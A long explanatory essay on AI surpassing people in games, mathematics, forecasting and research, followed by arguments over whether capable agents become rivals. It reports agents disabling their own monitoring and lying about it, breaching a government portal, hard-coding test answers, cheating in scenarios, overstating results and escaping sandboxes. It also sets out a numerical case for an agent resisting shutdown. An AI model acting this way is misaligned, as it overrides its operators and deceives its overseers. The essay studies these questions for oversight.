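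Copying a program's top-rated opening produces a new move only the first time someone does it. The rise in novelty therefore suggests that players were exploring as well as memorising, although many could have found different new moves by studying with programs at home. The comparison is also between two periods, and other aspects of professional Go may have changed between them. Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have" prompted players to abandon traditional strategies.

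AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, and some of what it learned may be new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal patterns for such ideas. They discarded ideas that another AI could not learn from examples, and ideas already common in human play. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining ideas. The grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four then did better on new positions based on the same ideas.

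The study had only four participants, and their improvement could partly reflect practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Solving puzzles also isn't the same as winning games. Still, the study is a rare direct test of whether people can learn from a superhuman system something that no person taught the system. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people knew but that people can still grasp it. Their method could hardly have shown otherwise, because they selected the ideas for being teachable.

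Players had a strong reason to learn from these programs because they would have to play the next tournament without them. An accountant or programmer who can keep the AI open all day has much less reason to learn from it, and may even lose skill. The improvement in Go is good evidence that people can learn from superhuman AI, but weaker evidence that they will learn when they are allowed to hand over the work.

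### A proof that outran its guide

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had chosen the problem long before he had an AI to help with it. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes his account of a secret plan from his student days to attempt the problem decades later and meanwhile learn every tool that might be useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives more of the announcement. Alpöge thought of combining two very different ideas that he and Claude had seen together in a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

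He gave one example for other mathematicians. An older argument that solves a related problem depends on multiplicity, the number of times an equation has the same root. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over the whole numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes this as a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

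Alpöge therefore chose the problem and the approach, and Claude did much of the work that followed. He is the main source for how they divided the work, and he works for the company that makes Claude, though his account is specific about what each of them did.

The proof came before people understood why the theorem was true. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the argument filled more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge had not yet written a formal paper when he announced it. Alpöge expected somebody to simplify the proof greatly, and five days after the announcement a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The shorter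 version is still far too long for a casual reader, but it is a more realistic starting point for people who want to know why the theorem is true.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that the proof might be mathematics' Move 37 moment. The comparison captures the surprise, but Claude was working on an approach that a mathematician had chosen, whereas Lee Sedol had not helped AlphaGo find its move.

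### Two proofs with less human direction

In late November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) said that people still set the agenda, supplied the first strategies and made sense of what the machines produced. Within a week, two results cast doubt on the claim that people supplied the first strategies.

One concerned the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule for transforming a space, such as rotating or stretching it. An invariant subspace is a smaller space inside it that the rule never moves anything out of. Such a subspace always exists in a complex space with any finite number of dimensions above one. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same is true for every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with a well-behaved notion of length and angle. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic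 posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that constructs an operator with no invariant subspace except the two trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space.

People had found this problem easy to get wrong. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that the subspace always exists, then withdrew their paper after someone found a gap in it within days. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a broader class of spaces, also posted a paper arguing that the subspace always exists, but Claude proved that it does not.

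An internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, it had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a more modest question. Both constructions build an operator out of blocks, but OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances. Anthropic's researchers later read and confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an outside check that ran the formal proof through three separate proof checkers and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

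People seem to have contributed less to finding this proof than to finding the Riemann proof, but they could understand it sooner because it was only five pages long. How much of a discovery people can understand evidently depends on more than how much they contributed to it.

The other result came from Google DeepMind. In some number systems, a number can be factored into primes in more than one way, and an object called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistics for these groups across infinite families of number systems. For a family called imaginary quadratic fields, they predicted that a class group has, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity (the equivalent of 1). Mathematicians proved the same average for third powers in 1971, but for fifth powers they could not even prove that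 the average stays finite.

DeepMind's system Cogentic reached the result in stages, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). It first showed that the average grows very slowly at most, then that it stays below a fixed limit, and finally that it is exactly 2. Cogentic runs many AI agents at once. Some write proofs independently, and others review them, assuming every step is wrong and every reference false until shown otherwise. Steps that survive review stay in a shared record even if the rest of the proof fails. The coordinating agent must not favour any mathematical idea.

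The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind said Cogentic made the discovery under Pagano's guidance. But according to 新智元's account of the paper, Pagano worked out the central idea only after the agents had finished the proof. These accounts can both be right, since someone can guide a search towards a target without knowing how the search will reach it.

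Pagano then generalised the idea from five to any odd prime and gave the method back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to show that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have class groups whose size is divisible by three. They also improved a bound for the case of seven. Of these results, this is the best example of AI extending what a person can think, because the machine found something nobody had known, a mathematician understood it well enough to generalise it, and the generalisation led to further theorems.

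### Papers without understanding

Researchers can also publish a machine's work without understanding it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting because its committee thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) limits each author to five submissions. Each submission is public, carries its authors' names and comes with a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

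The rules move the test of a mathematician from producing a proof to explaining one. A video is an imperfect test because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI had written. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. Submissions rose sharply despite the limit of five. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

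Hiring committees have the same problem when they judge a candidate by their papers. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) discusses a proposal from theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The cut-off implies that papers are no longer reasonable evidence of their author's ability unless they date from before the summer of 2026.

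### Forecasters at a tie

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets questions about future events and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. In its summer 2026 comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson calls this a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

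People still choose the questions and decide what counts as an answer. A forecaster's explanation of why something is likely can help someone who wants to prevent it, and forecasting scores don't measure that. But in little more than a year, professional forecasters have lost nearly all their advantage over AI at the narrow task of putting a probability on a question that someone else has written. Combining their forecasts with AI's may not help much, since people and AI tend to make similar errors.

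Neither Metaculus forecasters nor Claude expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz notes that in July the forecasters expected one in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected it around 2035. When someone asked Claude for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and dismissed anything above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated". It had failed to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

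### AI doing AI research

AI systems are learning to do the work that improves them. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly give directions and review the results. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though, since a program can be longer without being better.

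Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, which suggests that writing code had not been the main obstacle to faster progress.

Deciding which experiments to run may be a more serious obstacle. Researchers often call this ability "taste", and many expected people to keep their advantage in it longest. Jaffe and Sherburn tested it in *TasteVal* (October 2026) with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or the expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. On each task, they compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt among 24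 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used the experiments' computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

The models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was smooth, they went from matching the best human attempts to being 2.3 times as efficient in only about four months. Jaffe and Sherburn set the tasks, so the comparison does not cover choosing a research question.

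In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. An outside study would be more convincing, particularly because models may overrate work done by models.

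Epoch AI, a research group, found signs of that bias when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

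Epoch had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their success. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method.

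These findings can be reconciled with *TasteVal*. A model can be very good at choosing the next experiment once somebody has defined the task, and still be bad at recognizing that its first idea is unoriginal or that its report makes the main result hard to find. Epoch's staff had to apply those standards themselves. It is hard to say how long they will have to, since the models they tested in November may soon be out of date.

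### What chess can't show

As the machines improved, people in all these fields did less of the work themselves and more of the choosing and checking. In chess, they went from finding moves to choosing between programs, and then software took over that choice too. Engineers at Anthropic have moved from writing code to directing and reviewing it. In mathematics, Lean and Cogentic's reviewers already do much of the checking, so people may not keep the choosing and checking either.

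We also can't tell from chess how long that stage will last elsewhere. For at least a decade, working with a program seemed worthwhile to chess players. In mathematics, the stages have overlapped. Claude found the invariant subspace proof on 14 November, at the same company where the Riemann work was done and two days before Alpöge's timeline of that work ends. One of those proofs followed a mathematician's approach, and the other apparently did not.

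Chess is also unusually easy to hand over to a machine because its rules define winning. A company choosing a product or a government choosing a policy has to decide what would count as success, often while the people affected disagree. *TasteVal* and the Metaculus questions resemble chess in that someone set the aim before the machine started.

A clear goal also makes a machine easier to train, since engineers can reward it for getting closer. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky worries that this includes making AI better at building AI. Epoch's results suggest that some research tasks are still hard to test this way, because judging them takes an experienced reader.

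Ross King's survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes science as abstract and limited in scope, like chess and Go. King adds that nature is honest, whereas people in business, politics and war often try to deceive one another. King still considers people better than machines at recognising which questions are important and not merely answerable. That may be right, but none of these contests tested it, because people had chosen the questions. Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and mathematicians had agreed on its importance for more than a century before Claude worked on it.

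## Why might a capable assistant become a rival with aims of its own?

Some researchers expect AI systems that begin as helpful assistants, working on problems people have chosen, to end up working against the people who built them. They think that a capable enough agent, pursuing almost any goal, will eventually find people in its way, even if it never becomes malicious.

The argument has four premises:

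1. The most useful AI systems will be agents.
2. Training will give these agents goals that may differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. An agent is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has plenty of resources, so it has a reason to resist anyone who would correct it or switch it off.
4. An agent far more capable than people would win the conflict that followed.

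Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together 41%. Someone who gives each premise 50% should arrive at 6%. Fairly modest disagreements about each premise can therefore lead to very different overall estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the argument. They also think nobody has a sound basis for assigning it a probability, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

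### Tools that advise and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a research group Yudkowsky had co-founded. His review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that the group simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could. It scores the possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can ignore that route, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

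Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that differ only in their last step. Both calculate which action would do most to achieve some result, given the available data. A tool then displays the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Most software separates calculation from action, so he thought programmers could leave out the action and still have something extraordinarily useful. If more data were needed, the tool could show what to collect and why.

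People had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before anyone else did. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that was unlikely to apply a theory of safe design, so security measures were needed to prevent the launch. This was a reasonable criticism of the Institute's research plans, but it didn't show that people would build only tools.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs limited to advising people won't stay that way, partly because having a person approve every action slows the system down. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes about 65 seconds, 92% of it spent on approval. Removing the person would then make the process about 12 times faster. People also want results more than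 advice, just as someone who asks for directions usually wants to get to the destination.

Gwern adds that acting makes a system better at thinking, because an agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to spend on a question and which experiment to run next. Where acting doesn't help, the agent can just answer questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as any tool. This comparison leaves out safety, and a hospital might sensibly prefer a slightly worse system that can't act without permission. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure for it to continue.

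In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued for a third possibility, that superhuman ability could come as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. A translation system might know a great deal of history and chemistry and still have no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Other services could develop new services, so AI could improve AI without any single system rewriting itself. Some services might be agents, but with limited jobs.

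Drexler also thought competition would create much more pressure to hand over some decisions than others. In a market or a battle, a fast reaction may be worth the risk of giving a machine control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually leave time for people to weigh advice, so there is less reason to hand them over. Gwern's own example of high-speed share trading fits this pattern because seconds matter there, but few choices about a company's future are that urgent.

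Gwern worries that a tool's summary could leave out a serious drawback. Drexler answers that this depends on how developers train the adviser. If they reward a medical AI for how well patients do, it can score better by persuading patients to choose the treatment it prefers. If they reward it for accurately predicting what would happen under each treatment, it has no incentive to persuade them. He admits that customers may still choose the system with the most appealing advice.

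By late 2026 companies had chosen to build agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain that users want agents and investors are excited about them. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

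Drexler was right that people would mostly give agents limited jobs, as DeepMind does in Cogentic. But he expected specialised systems to do specialised work, whereas one general model can now fill nearly any role once engineers put it in a harness. A job that would take a person 27 hours also leaves many choices to the agent, which can take a step nobody would have approved even if its only aim is to finish the job.

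### Goals that nobody asked for

Developers train a modern AI by scoring its attempts at many tasks, and a training program adjusts billions of numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write its goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs are "grown, not crafted". If the scoring overlooks some form of cheating, training will reward it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an AI in a boat-racing game that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race.

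Language models have done similar things. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, sometimes produced the exact values that a programming test checked for instead of solving the general problem. Some users found that it also hid what it had done. Nobody at Anthropic had asked for this, and the users wanted working programs.

These cases show that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but not that the model still has aims after the test. Drexler points out that a reward is a signal for adjusting the system during training, and the finished system need not seek rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, since they called the fourth chapter of their book "You Don't Get What You Train For". A finished agent is therefore less likely to be obsessed with its score, but developers also can't tell from the score what the agent will pursue.

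Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so he warned against relying on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is good and then want it. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be superb at all of these and use them only to calculate digits of pi. Even if moral truths exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system might plan brilliantly without that understanding.

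The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. Bostrom thought a machine that valued only calculating digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That seems less obvious now that models learn from human writing, in which people often explain what they care about. But a model can predict what people care about without caring about it too.

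Experiments suggest that training can influence a model's conduct but doesn't reliably control it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This is decent evidence that an agent's goals may differ from the intended ones, but not that they will be as strange as calculating pi.

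Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a badly mistaken system would never get important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Organisations usually make a system prove itself on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones.

This would catch a clumsy system, but perhaps not one that behaved well only during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and treat it as an engineering problem. Testers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception, which they could never do with a human suspect. However, Lindsey says that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are useful enough for Anthropic to run monitors based on them, but not yet reliable enough to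 be the main defence.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A test result is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model knows that people are watching, although it may still behave the same way when they are not.

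Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. The term is less dismissive than it sounds. They compare the risk to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The astronomers were right to take further measurements, which ruled out an impact.

### Selection without a designer

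In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems could develop unwanted goals through evolution, without a training accident. He argues that they meet the usual conditions for evolution because they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and some versions spread more than others. Companies keep and copy the agents that bring in the most money or influence. If agents that deceive people or make themselves hard to remove do better in that competition, those traits could spread even though nobody wanted them.

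People can also select for good behaviour, as dog breeders have done for thousands of years. Narayanan and Kapoor think markets often do this. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety record and took the lead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. But they also note that social media companies neglected safety without losing much business, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

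Selection therefore depends a great deal on what customers can see. If one agent admits a failure and another conceals one, a customer who can't detect the concealment will probably keep the second. Public comparisons of how often agents cheat could reverse that preference.

Drexler accepts that such pressures exist but not that they create an agent with a will. Useful software attracts investment, so AI systems in general may become more durable and get more computing power. He compares this to tendencies in an economy or an ecosystem, which can arise without anyone intending them. Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on a single will either, since many separate agents could each act against people's interests. It does depend on selection favouring harmful traits more strongly than people select against them, which researchers could try to measure.

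### Reasons to stay switched on

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. This is the best-known explanation of why a harmless goal might lead to harmful behaviour. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thought the word misleading, because most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would disrupt their other plans, and nobody has a drive to file them. He preferred the term "instrumental goals", meaning things an agent seeks because they help it get something else.

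Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If it could prevent the shutdown without interfering with the task, its chance would rise to 90%. An agent that cared only about the task would therefore have a reason to resist, even if it placed no value on its own existence.

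Now suppose the operators would replace it with another agent that had an 85% chance of finishing the same task. If the first agent doesn't resist, the chance of success is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 89.5%.

Resisting now adds only half a percentage point, so even a slight risk of provoking the operators would make it a bad idea. Bostrom similarly argues that software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy. It has more reason to protect its goal. If the operators planned to give the replacement a different task, most of the nine-point gain from resisting would return.

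Bostrom lists three other things that would help with a wide range of goals: greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He applies the argument to an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there were 32 and acquire more equipment for further checks. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do, it would never have a reason to stop.

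A small penalty for each check changes that result. Suppose the first check adds one percentage point to the agent's chance of success, the second adds a hundredth of a point, and the agent counts each check as a loss of a tenth of a point. It will check once and stop. This supports Drexler's view that goals with limits on time and resources give an agent little reason to seek power. He also uses Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis to argue that a superhuman system can have a small goal, since the thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But developers would have to get those limits into the agent's actual goal, and training is not yet reliable enough to guarantee it.

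Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a program told to play the best possible chess could benefit from turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. In another version of Minsky's example, the machine turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude has now proved the hypothesis without doing this, but that is only weak evidence for Drexler, because Claude had a limited task and no way to seize the planet's resources.

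The reasoning also allows for agents that cooperate. Bostrom notes that an agent might keep its commitments so that others will deal with it, and that seeking more resources may not be worthwhile if they are hard to obtain or competitors already hold them. He worries that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits would stop once it no longer did. While an agent still depends on people, one would expect it to behave well whether it is trustworthy or just waiting until it no longer needs them.

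### People with AI against AI

If "far more capable" means better at getting one's way, a far more capable agent would win by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this circularity by separating capability, what a system could do, from power, the ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can still prevent AI systems from gaining dangerous power by limiting their access, monitoring them, making their actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They don't think a person should have to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without scrutiny or the company would lose to a less careful competitor.

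"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and that it isn't more intelligent than such people in any useful sense. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because human-AI pairs often did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. People might still control a system that outperforms them, as a company's owners control managers who know the business better, but they can't count on matching its judgement.

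Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but it looks much less safe now that professional forecasters have lost nearly all their lead over AI.

The evidence on persuasion is also uncomfortable for Narayanan and Kapoor. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI did better than debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test. Persuading a guard to open a door is a different task. But if AI can already beat professionals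 at raising donations, it would be unwise to rely on the guard resisting it.

Drexler expects a well-prepared world to survive even a hostile superhuman agent, because equally capable AI systems could be guarding it. He argues that these guards would find it hard to conspire if they were numerous, had different histories and opposing tasks, and couldn't observe most of one another's decisions. Developers would have to build in that variety deliberately, because copies of one model wouldn't be independent, and Shi and colleagues found that even models from different companies share mistakes.

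Preparation matters especially in computer security. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. The result shows that an agent can be very good at attacking a network, but not that it would beat an alert defender using AI of similar strength.

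Narayanan and Kapoor expect time to prepare because organisations adopt new technology slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that a technology's effects can arrive gradually "at first" even if it is unlike earlier technologies. Slow adoption also offers less protection against an agent that already has access to important systems, since the agent doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. If AI research speeds up enough, Good's intelligence explosion could leave even less time to prepare.

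### What agents did in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June. In the most prominent case, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

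On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These reports show that such things happen, but not how often. OpenAI found the cases, chose which to publish, and hasn't compared their number with the total number of tasks its agents carried out. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it, so a long list may partly reflect good monitoring.

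Gray Swan, a security startup, ran agents from several companies through the same 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) shows enormous differences:

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
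| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Two models from the same company differ almost eightfold in how often they cheat, so cheating is evidently not a fixed consequence of being an agent. It also does not simply rise with ability, because some of the strongest public models cheated least. The company with the lowest rate also published the 19 cases. This is not a contradiction, because an agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks will still do so 100 times in a million. The rates in Gray Swan's scenarios may be quite different from those in ordinary use.

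In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

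If limited ability is the main protection, it will weaken as models improve. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be roughly a tenfold increase in a year. A review of July's models is therefore little guide to the models of the following July, although completing tasks ten times as long does not make a model ten times as dangerous.

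### Telling a rival from a bad assistant

An agent that weakens its own monitoring has overstepped its instructions, but it is not necessarily a rival. It may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, or training may have made it so persistent that it removes any obstacle to finishing a task. Either fault could do serious damage, but a rival would pursue its own aim across tasks.

A false denial is more worrying than the overstepping itself, because hiding things is part of what one would expect from a rival. But training can also teach a model to produce whatever answer ends an awkward conversation. A single incident is compatible with all of these explanations, so investigators would need to change the circumstances and see what the agent does next:

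| Change | A misunderstanding | Excessive persistence | A lasting conflict of aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the prohibition clearly | Stops | May continue | Continues if it expects to get away with it |
| Make overstepping useless for the task | May continue by mistake | Stops | Continues if it serves the other aim |
| Assign unrelated tasks | No consistent purpose | Removes whatever blocks each task | Keeps working towards the same end |

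Strong evidence of rivalry would be an agent that repeatedly gave up success at its assigned tasks to gain the same thing each time, such as access or protection from being changed, and hid what it was doing. The evidence would be stronger if the agent found new ways to do this after developers had tried to train the behaviour out. The published accounts of OpenAI's cases don't show this pattern, but they don't rule it out, particularly as OpenAI can't fully explain what happened.

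An agent that recognised these tests could pass them by behaving well. This is a problem for people who believe in hidden rivals, because they can explain away any amount of good behaviour. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint in its title. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are hardly neutral, since their critics say their own work in AI will destroy the world, but the complaint is fair when people treat both good and bad behaviour as evidence for their theory.

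The argument for rivalry can be stated in a testable form. If agents develop instrumental goals as they become more capable, they should increasingly seek access and protection that their tasks don't require, unless developers intervene. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so part of the improvement could come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

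## Could people lose out even if every AI did as it was told?

Obedient AI could weaken people's judgement, take over the work that gives them bargaining power, and free those in charge from having to listen to anyone else, just as a rival AI might, even if nobody wanted this to happen. Each student, company or government may have a good reason to hand a task to AI, yet most people could end up worse off once enough tasks are handed over. Researchers can test the effect on individuals by taking the AI away and seeing what they can still do, but the case for similar effects on economies and governments rests mainly on argument.

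### Students who asked for the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. One group had only ordinary materials such as textbooks. Another also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same kind of model but gave hints instead of answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers.

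During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. Then everyone took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, equivalent to a student getting about 50 marks instead of 60. The GPT Tutor group did only about as well as the textbook group, despite its much higher practice scores. Practice scores are therefore a poor guide to what students learn with an AI.

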